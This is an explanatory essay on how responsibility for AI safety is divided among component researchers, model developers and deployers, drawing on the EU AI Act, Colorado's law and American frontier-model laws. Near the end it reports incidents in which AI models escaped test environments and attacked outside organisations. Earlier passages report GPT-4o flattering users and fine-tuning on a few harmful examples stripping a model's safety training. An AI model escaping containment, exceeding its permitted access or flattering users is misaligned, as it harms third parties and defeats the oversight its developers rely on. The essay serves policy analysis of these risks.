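# Who should answer for AI safety: component researchers, model developers or deployers

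## The layers of an AI system and the ways of being responsible for it

Responsibility for AI safety concerns which of the people and organisations behind an AI product must act to prevent harm, and which must pay once harm has happened. The question is hard because few AI products come from a single maker. A hospital that uses an AI assistant has usually bought it from a software firm. That firm pays a larger company for access to the model inside it, which the larger company trained with methods that researchers elsewhere had published for anyone to use. Most of the argument is about the companies that train models and the organisations that use them. A smaller and less settled part is about the researchers who published the methods, who may never have heard of the product that caused the harm.

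Legislators and courts have begun to decide who is responsible. The European Union's AI Act sets separate obligations for those who supply models, those who build systems on them and those who use the systems. American courts decide case by case. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) notes that Google remained a defendant in a suit over a chatbot user's suicide although it had no direct part in deploying the chatbot. The suit alleged that Google had contributed foundational technology while knowing the risks.

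### From published methods to users

Published methods form the lowest layer. A general component is a method or software part that works in almost any AI model. A component researcher invents or publishes one without training or selling the model that later uses it. Programmers turn the method into code and put it in a software library, a collection of functions that other people can call from their own programs. Many libraries are open source, so anyone may read, copy and use them for free, and volunteers often maintain them.

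Training a model also takes computers and data. Companies such as Nvidia and TSMC design and make the chips, cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services rent out computers that contain them, and data suppliers collect and label text and images. The model developer uses all of this to train the model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the data. It then makes the model available to others.

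Another firm, the modifier, may then change the model, for example by training it further on medical text. A system provider builds an application on the model and offers it under its own name, and a deployer uses that application in its own work. Users type in the questions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recipients" for people who experience what the system does without having had any part in producing it. In a hospital, the nurse is a user and the patient is a recipient. The meaning of "deployer" varies across this literature. Reed and colleagues follow industry usage and apply it to the firm that adapts a model, while the AI Act applies it to the organisation that puts the finished system to use. The Act's meaning is the safer one to assume.

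A stack of layers is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and used more than 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, to extract the relationships between about 9,700 organisations. The resulting network contains loops, because data from users flows back to improve models. One organisation often holds several positions. For example, OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model developer and the operator of its own chatbot. The map is densest around the large developers and covers organisations rather than individuals, so it shows little about a researcher who posts a method online and has no further involvement.

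Other accounts leave out the researcher who only publishes methods. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants into six roles, from infrastructure providers to consumers, and none of them fits that researcher. Hilbert's five layers begin with the objective function, the formula that defines what a model should optimise for, and he treats the model's architecture as a choice of the developer who adopts it. By contrast, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, works backwards from the harm and defines the upstream provider as whoever supplied the part "that the harm acted through or that failed". Under that definition, the maintainers of a faulty library could count as upstream providers.

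### What attention, optimizers and memory modules do

Attention is the operation a model uses to calculate how relevant the parts of its input are to each other. The model first splits the input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image. For each piece, it scores the relevance of every other piece, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the contents of the pieces in those proportions. If the contents are v₁, v₂ and so on, and the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, the result is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …. In a translation tool, this lets the model give the French word for "it" the gender of the noun it refers to. In a weapon that identifies vehicles in drone footage, it links a patch of wheel to a patch of chassis. The operation is the same in both systems, and training sets the numbers that produce the weights.

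An optimizer works only during training. The model makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and calculus gives a gradient for every parameter, which shows the direction and steepness of the change in error. The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into adjustments. The simplest rule is new value = old value − step size × gradient. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, refines it by rescaling each parameter's step according to how large that parameter's recent gradients have been, as *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. A newer optimizer, Muon, handles the parameters as whole tables of numbers and evens out each adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate it. None of these rules has a term for the model's purpose, so the optimizer reduces error in the same way whether the model is a translator or a missile's target recogniser.

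Research on the Muon optimizer provides direct evidence of this generality. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon reached a lower error in all 20 paired tests when both optimizers had the same amount of data, but AdamW was still ahead on language when compared by training time. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that other researchers have used Muon-style updates for recommendation models.

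Muon also illustrates how fast a component can move up the layers. Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that by 2025 other organisations had used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists DeepSeek-V4. Muon's appeal was lower cost, since it needs roughly half the computation for the same result at that scale. The choice of optimizer also affects the finished model. A modifier who uses Muon to train a model further gets worse results if the developer originally used Adam, AdamW's predecessor.

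A memory module lets a model draw on information from outside the text in front of it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes knowledge in the model's parameters, the working context of the current conversation, and an external store that the model can consult. The system saves facts to the external store as they come up, searches it when a new question arrives, and adds the closest matches to the model's input. A translation tool can use this to keep a client's preferred terms, and a weapon can use it to keep a vehicle's last known position. The form of the memory matters to those who build on the module or deploy it, because it affects how easily they can correct errors. Entries in an external store are usually readable, so a hospital could in principle find a wrong one and delete it. *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out that memory in the model's parameters is less transparent and harder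 to edit safely.

The three components are equally general, but they differ in how close they are to an accident. The optimizer is used only in training, before anyone buys the product. Attention and memory run every time someone uses the product, and a memory module also handles the user's own information.

### Duties, liability and norms

Being "responsible" for an AI system may mean having a safety duty, being liable for harm or being subject to a professional norm. A safety duty requires action before harm occurs, such as testing a product, documenting its limits or reporting incidents. Liability is the obligation to compensate someone afterwards. It may depend on proof of carelessness, or it may be strict, in which case a defect in the product is enough. A professional norm is an expectation among colleagues with no legal force, for instance that authors should discuss how others might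 misuse their method. A researcher who ignores it may lose standing or a publication.

In practice, a party can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. A deployer can fulfil every safety duty and still owe compensation, and a researcher can be subject to a norm without owing anyone money. The kinds of responsibility also serve different purposes. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hospital whose speech-to-text supplier issues an update that transcribes certain accents badly. Errors enter the patients' records, and a second company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, starts to miss cases. The hospital could stop using the tools, the supplier could fix the update, somebody could compensate the patients, and all of them could agree to test future updates. Liability directly secures only the compensation, although the prospect of paying may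 also make firms careful. Liability is also slow. Hilbert observes that lawsuits take years, and he contrasts them with the passenger screening that American airports introduced in 1973, which he credits with ending a wave of dozens of hijackings a year.

Four tests recur in nearly every argument about where a duty or a liability should fall.

- Control: could this party have changed the thing that went wrong? *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the test strictly. A record that a firm owns the deployed system does not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control.
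- Foresight: could the party have known that this kind of harm was likely? Hilbert compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker did not choose any particular roll, but did choose the die, and for him it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable.
- Cost of prevention: which party could have avoided the harm most cheaply? Economists of law call that party the least-cost avoider.
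- Benefit: who gains from the activity? The thought is that a company should not keep the profits of a risky product and leave the losses to strangers.

Reed and colleagues propose a similar list (contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm) but leave out benefit. These tests often point to different parties. They say developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while users know the use but may not know the weaknesses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same split between model developers, which generally have more expertise and money, and the firms closer to the customer, which know more about the setting.

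### The triage case

A single invented case makes it possible to compare the answers. Triage is the sorting of emergency patients by urgency.

Researchers at a university publish a memory method that lets a model write notes into a store and later retrieve the notes that most resemble a new question. Their paper reports how often the model recalls the right fact in tests with one user at a time. They earn nothing from the method. Volunteers implement it faithfully in a free open-source library. A model developer uses the library to train a general model and sells access to businesses in many trades. A software firm builds an emergency triage assistant on the model and sells it to hospitals under its own name. One hospital installs the assistant in its emergency department, where all the nurses on shift share one store of notes and may overrule the assistant's suggestions. Nobody has tested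 the memory with notes on many patients in one store.

A man comes in after a fall. He takes a blood thinner, which makes a blow to the head more dangerous. When the nurse enters his details, the assistant retrieves the medication list of another patient with a similar name and complaint. That list contains no blood thinner, and the assistant suggests low urgency. The nurse accepts the suggestion. The man waits three hours with a bleed in his skull and survives with lasting brain damage.

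Each part of the story has a real counterpart. Xi's *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an evaluation in which nurses using an AI triage tool identified critical patients more accurately. Ashour and El-Banna's *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (2026), a review of 27 studies of triage technology, is more cautious. It finds that the models separate high-risk from low-risk patients well, but that hospitals need trials at several sites before routine use. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI-generated summary put a wrong diabetes diagnosis in the notes of a healthy British man in his twenties, and that a nurse questioned it before it harmed him.

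Shared memory is a known weak point. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants whose memory many people write to and read from, using scripted episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and homes. The medical episodes included 192 checks in which the person asking was not entitled to some or all of the information. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the assistants failed between 10.4% and 28.6% of these checks, depending on the memory method. A closer analysis of a weaker model found that confusion between patients was one of the frequent causes. The failures were privacy breaches rather than clinical mistakes, because the assistant either told the wrong person something or did not restrict its answer. However, the same confusion at a worse moment could cause the triage accident.

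By OpenAI's own account, an older incident in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window. The fault lay in an open-source library that reuses connections to a store of user data. If a program cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could pick it up. The library's maintainers had written the faulty code, but the bug exposed data after OpenAI changed its own server in a way that caused a surge of cancellations.

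There are four competing positions on who should be responsible in cases like these. The first is to regulate what hospitals, employers and other organisations do with AI, and to place no special duties on general methods and models. The second is to put the main burden on model developers, because a small number of well-funded companies make choices that carry over into every later product. The third is to divide the duties along the chain, so that each party answers for what it knows and controls. The fourth is to leave most duties with developers and deployers but give component researchers some as well, such as trying to examine and report how their methods affect safety.

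## The case for regulating uses and leaving general technology alone

Under the first position, the hospital in the triage case would have to follow the rules of emergency medicine, and the software firm perhaps the rules for medical products. The memory researchers and the model developer would have no special duty. Supporters make an economic argument about inventors and a safety argument about where harm comes from. Both arguments are stronger for exempting researchers than for exempting the companies that train models.

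### Why burdens on inventors may cost more than they seem

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; final version in the *Journal of Econometrics*, 1995) is about why a few technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, seem to drive whole eras of growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared electricity with information technology, restate the three marks of such a technology. It spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper for its users, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. Attention has all three. A single optimizer is a weaker candidate because it matters only to people who train models, but it helps AI keep improving.

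The policy argument comes from the third mark. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one sector improves the general technology and many other sectors invent applications for it. Improving the technology makes inventing applications more profitable, and inventing more applications makes improving the technology more profitable. But each side pays the whole cost of its investment and collects only part of the gain, so both invest less than would be best for everyone. The application sectors also benefit each other. If hospitals' purchases pay for a better model, translators get the better model too, but hospitals don't consider that when deciding how much to buy.

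A legal burden can deter an inventor from making an improvement that would benefit society, because the inventor captures only part of its value. Suppose an improvement costs C to make and is worth V to society, and the inventor captures a share s of that value. The inventor goes ahead only if sV > C, or if sV > C + B when the law adds a burden B. With C = 10, V = 60 and s = 0.2, the inventor expects to receive 12 and spend 10, and so goes ahead. A burden of 3 raises the cost to 13, so the inventor gives up and society loses a net gain of 50. The same burden would not deter an inventor who captured the full 60.

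This is a real consideration, but it doesn't justify leaving general technology alone, because V leaves out accidents. Suppose the same improvement would cause strangers 55 in accident losses, and the duty would prevent 50 of that. Without the duty, society loses 5 overall. With it, society gains 42, and the only remaining problem is that the inventor is 1 short, which a small grant would fix. A government can subsidise inventors to correct for too little invention and still impose a safety duty.

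The sectors also depend on each other. Heavy rules for hospitals and employers lower T, which shrinks the market for the general technology and so slows its inventors too. The value of s also varies a great deal. The university researchers in the triage case earn nothing from their method, whereas Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that model developers are few and have immense market power.

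### The argument from context

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's Brain research team, argues that safety regulation should target applications rather than the underlying technology. His usual example is an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so its safety depends on what people build with it. Ng used the example in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess before release whether those models could cause critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025, Ng regretted that the US Senate had dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

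Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was more worried that safety rules for development would concentrate power. In his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he compared a general model to a computer, which will run whatever program its owner gives it. A developer can guarantee that nobody misuses the model only by keeping people away from it. Howard therefore expected such rules to leave the strongest models with a few companies and governments, while everyone else had to ask for access. He wanted the law to govern what people do with models instead.

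The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a more technical version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A shop owner and a fraudster may send a model the same request for a persuasive email, so the model cannot distinguish them. The information that would, such as who receives the email and what the link does, is outside the model. They concluded that the main defences against misuse, such as email filters, should be outside it too. They still wanted models to be tested, but more as an early warning of what attackers could do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* extended this into a broader proposal that societies prepare to absorb misuse and accidents and rely less on controlling models.

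Safety engineers have long assessed systems for specific uses. As McDermid, Jia and Habli explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), engineers assess a self-driving car for a particular road layout, speed limit and range of weather. In the triage accident, the memory method worked as its inventors intended. It would have been harmless in a translator's private glossary, but the emergency department's shared store made it dangerous.

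Wang and colleagues also argue that when legislators ignore context, rules for a model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A children's story generator and a lending tool may run on the same model, but they share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. A threshold for computation may cover a harmless climate model and miss a disinformation bot trained with little computation. Firms can also avoid technical definitions by changing their methods. When European law singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

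The obvious reply is that some dangers do not depend on the context in which a system is used. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe responded to Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Korzekwa had objected earlier, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), that many policy proposals overlook how hard it is to create powerful AI safely. If a system can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, rules for deployers come too late to prevent that damage.

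Wang and colleagues concede much of this. They accept rules for the technology itself on three conditions: that rules for uses are impractical, that the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the benefits outweigh the harms. Their candidates include restricting help with biological weapons and requiring filters that stop image generators from producing fake intimate pictures of real people, since that harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo. They make one of the more careful academic cases for regulating uses, yet they state outright that upstream providers, which include model developers, should not be exempt from responsibility for downstream harm.

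### Substantial lawful uses

American copyright law contains a version of the same argument. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers copied television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The majority held that a company selling copying equipment is not liable for its customers' infringements if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses, and that recording a programme to watch it later was such a use.

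The Court set a limit in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster distributed software that could share both lawful and pirated files. But the company had sought to attract former users of Napster, a service that courts had already stopped for infringement, and had not tried to filter out pirated music. The justices held unanimously that a distributor who promotes infringement is liable for it, even if the product also has lawful uses.

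The Court strengthened the protection in *Cox v. Sony Music*, decided on March 25, 2026. Record labels had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirates, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. All nine justices ruled for Cox. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* reports that the majority requires a plaintiff to prove the provider intended infringement, which the plaintiff can do only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a service counts as tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

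The justices were less united on the reasoning. Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that seven of them seem to have discarded a standard that appeals courts had applied for over 50 years, which made a party liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as Axios reported in *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026).

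Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* that the ruling could affect generative AI services. The ruling looks about as favourable as it could be for component researchers, since nobody tailors an attention mechanism to piracy. It would also weaken claims like the one in the chatbot suicide suit, that Google contributed technology while knowing the risks, if courts applied the same test to them.

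They have no obligation to, because *Cox* concerns copyright. More fundamentally, the lawful-uses rule is close to irrelevant to malfunctions. It protects the seller of a tool that works from responsibility for what a wrongdoer does with it, which makes it a good answer to complaints about misuse. In the triage case there is no wrongdoer, because the assistant fails in its intended use. If Betamax recorders had caught fire, their many lawful uses would not have helped Sony.

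### Boilers and wiring

Earlier general technologies did get safety codes. Steam boilers powered mills, ships and pumps, and exploded in all three. After a series of steamboat disasters, Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, under which federal inspectors tested boilers with water pressure and licensed the engineers who ran them. Rules for boilers on land came later. In 1905 a boiler explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, destroyed a shoe factory and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote rules for building boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers adopted a national code in 1915. The code covered materials, construction and safe working pressure, so it bound manufacturers once states adopted it. Separate inspection rules applied to owners.

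Electrical safety rules developed slightly differently. The National Electrical Code of 1897 dealt mainly with wiring, so it bound installers most directly. Manufacturers came under pressure from insurers, who funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods, and from local inspectors, who came to expect tested equipment. Ng's electric motor is an awkward example for his argument, because Underwriters Laboratories publishes a safety standard for electric motors, and a manufacturer can have a motor tested against it before anyone decides whether to put it in a blender.

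None of these codes put a duty on someone merely for inventing a better valve or a new kind of motor. Inventors who also ran factories, as Thomas Edison did, had to meet the standards as manufacturers. The history therefore supports exempting component researchers, but gives little support to exempting whoever builds and sells the general machine, which in AI is the model developer.

A defender of the use-based view could answer that boilers are a special case. Boilers kill people mainly by bursting, they burst for the same reasons in a school as in a ship, and an engineer can calculate the pressure a boiler will stand. A language model has no equivalent limit. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that test results for a general model depend so heavily on how someone later adapts and prompts it that they predict little about a particular application. That seems right for the triage error,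 which no test of the bare model would have revealed, but wrong for a model that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, which is dangerous in much the same way whichever product contains it. The boiler comparison deserves more weight if many of AI's serious harms are like the weapon instructions, and less if few are.

### The European dispute of 2021 to 2023

European legislators argued over this question. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, attached duties to a system's intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, so it had no place for a model without a particular purpose. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, proposed making this gap explicit. Under its proposal, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act, and a company that put one to a high-risk use would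 take on the duties.

Large American developers liked that approach. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. They said that the firm choosing the use knows the setting, can test for it and can decline to go ahead, whereas a developer would have to prepare for every conceivable use.

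Critics answered that customers often cannot fix what the developer got wrong. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief, signed by more than 50 experts, against leaving general-purpose AI out of regulation. They argued that some risks enter through the training data and design, where a small firm buying access can neither see nor change them. This argument uses the control test from the previous section against developers. They also warned that developers would escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer against high-risk use.

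The Council's new position, adopted in December 2022, would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to later rules. ChatGPT had appeared a week earlier, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on model developers. That November, France, Germany and Italy made one more attempt to keep the law focused on uses. They circulated a paper arguing that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, and proposed codes of conduct for model developers, without sanctions at first. Industrial policy probably played a part, since France had a promising developer in Mistral and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The three governments lost most of the argument in December 2023, and the final Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

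### Colorado's law

Colorado has gone in the opposite direction. Its AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups of people. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was on the way. Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, two weeks after its introduction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

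Colorado's revision of its 2024 AI law mainly replaces prevention with disclosure. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Deployers must instead tell people that they use automated technology in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, explain the technology's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and offer a chance to correct the data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes, but this overstates the change, because the 2024 law already applied to systems that help to make such decisions.

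The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is unusually clear about the lower layers. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if the component is designed, marketed or otherwise intended for a covered decision system. Even then, the maker is exempt if someone builds the component into such a system without the maker's actual knowledge. A researcher who publishes a general memory method is well outside this definition. General chatbots are also outside it, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and that a usage policy forbids that use. The policy requirement resembles the disclaimer AI Now warned about, but the exemption should fail for a landlord who sets up a chatbot to rank tenants, because the landlord plainly intends that use.

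The law also requires developers who sell systems for these decisions to supply instructions, a description of the training data and a list of known limitations, and to give notice of important updates. Deployers need some of this information to meet their own duties. A deployer must tell a rejected applicant what kinds of data the system used, but only as far as the developer has provided that information. In discrimination suits, courts are to divide fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is not liable under that provision for uses it neither intended nor documented.

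Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no record of results yet. The argument over the implementing rules was still going on in the autumn. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts the law with California's rules, which take effect the same day. Colorado's law reaches further because it covers tools that merely guide a decision and applies to businesses of any size, while California's rules cover only systems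 that replace human decision-making and only businesses above certain thresholds.

The triage accident would still fall largely outside the act. Colorado exempts hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law, and their contractors, from nearly all of these duties. It also exempts medical devices under federal oversight. The hospital would have to give its patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The injured man would have to seek compensation under malpractice and product liability law, which the act does not change.

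## The case for placing the main burden on model developers

People who hold the second position think legislators should begin with the company that trained the model, because its choices carry over into every product that other firms build on the model. They think the hospital and the software firm in the triage case share some of the blame too.

### Why developers

Developers are few enough to supervise. A regulator with fifty engineers could get to know the 36 developers on Cen and colleagues' map quite well, but it could only spot-check the thousands of other organisations.

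Developers also control things that their customers can neither see nor change, as the AI Now Institute argued in 2023. They decide what data the model learns from, which behaviour training rewards and which tests the model must pass before release. Products built on the same model therefore inherit its defects, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They also inherit the repairs, at least when the developer runs the model on its own computers.

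A model developer can have knowledge and control that its customers lack. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Within days OpenAI was restoring the earlier version for everyone. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was behaving slightly oddly, but that it went ahead because its measurements and a small trial with users looked good. Customers did not know about the testers' doubts and could not have restored the old model themselves.

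The argument is weaker when a developer publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, because it cannot withdraw the copies and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. It is also weaker for faults that, like the triage error, arise only in a particular setting that the developer may not have known about. A rule could still require developers to test for foreseeable uses of a memory, or to warn customers about untested uses.

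### What the AI Act requires of developers

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It requires two sets of documents. The first, which the authorities can request, describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests showed. The second is for firms that want to build the model into their own systems, and it must help them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own obligations under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents of this second set, including the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data.

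The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers that release a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

In the triage case, the software firm would be entitled to the second set, but it might not have learned anything useful from it. The Act requires a description of the model's limitations, but it doesn't list the tests that a developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must run to find them. Since nobody had tested the shared memory, the documentation could meet the minimum list without mentioning the fault.

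Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the products built on them. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the models and the computers they run on against attack.

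The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the group because of its abilities or reach. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose at all, which is that its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

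### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many firms train an existing model further. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a firm that does this becomes the provider of a new model if its further training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Without a threshold, either a dentist's software supplier might have to document a model it had barely changed, or a company could retrain a model almost completely and leave the original developer to answer for the result.

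A common approximation for language models makes it possible to see what this means in practice:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the line for modifiers of that model is a third of this, 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the software firm in the triage case trained the model further on 100 million tokens of medical text, it would use 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider. To cross the line, it would have to train on about five trillion tokens, far more text than exists on emergency medicine.

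Developers often keep their training computation secret, so the guidelines give a fallback threshold for modifiers that cannot find out or estimate the figure. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. A firm that knows the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train can use up to 2.1 × 10²⁴ of its own before it becomes a provider, but a firm that cannot work that out becomes one at about 3.3 × 10²², a threshold roughly 63 times lower.

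A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if they applied to the original model. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, but they indicate how it will enforce the Act.

The one-third rule is easy to apply and spares small firms paperwork they could not do well, but it is a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. A change that small can matter more for safety than training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, yet it falls below the rule's threshold. The modifier might still have duties under Article 25, which covers changes to high-risk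 systems, but only if the finished product is high-risk.

### Three American state laws

American states have taken a lighter approach to the same companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the vetoed SB 1047, also wrote California's SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new bill as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. SB 53 became law that September and took effect in January 2026.

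The reasoning behind the law is close to the general case for placing the burden on developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and that it gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence about risks that later legislators can use.

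SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training after the first run. That is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Whoever trains such a model must publish basic facts about it on release, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

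New York and Illinois followed California's example. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue figure as California's law, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which no other state had required (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

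The audit is probably the most important difference between these laws. A company that writes its own framework can write one that is easy to meet, and California and New York mostly rely on public embarrassment and occasional questions from officials to prevent this. The fines won't do much, since California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales, which is $300 million for a company that sells $10 billion a year.

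The states also require developers to give less information to the firms that use their models. California requires developers to publish a report on intended uses, which is a poor substitute for the documents that Article 53 requires them to give their customers. SB 53 also creates safety duties without giving injured people a new right to compensation, which bills in Congress would add at the federal level.

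### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that the models had escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. A later OpenAI technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that the company used only internally, as quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Anthropic also reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

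No deployer was involved in either case. Nobody had built an application, chosen a use or agreed to terms of service, and the affected organisations were not customers of the product that attacked them. A law like Colorado's, which is triggered by a decision about someone's job or loan, would not have applied. Only the developers could have kept the tests contained. Korzekwa had warned about this when he objected to treating AI safety as product safety.

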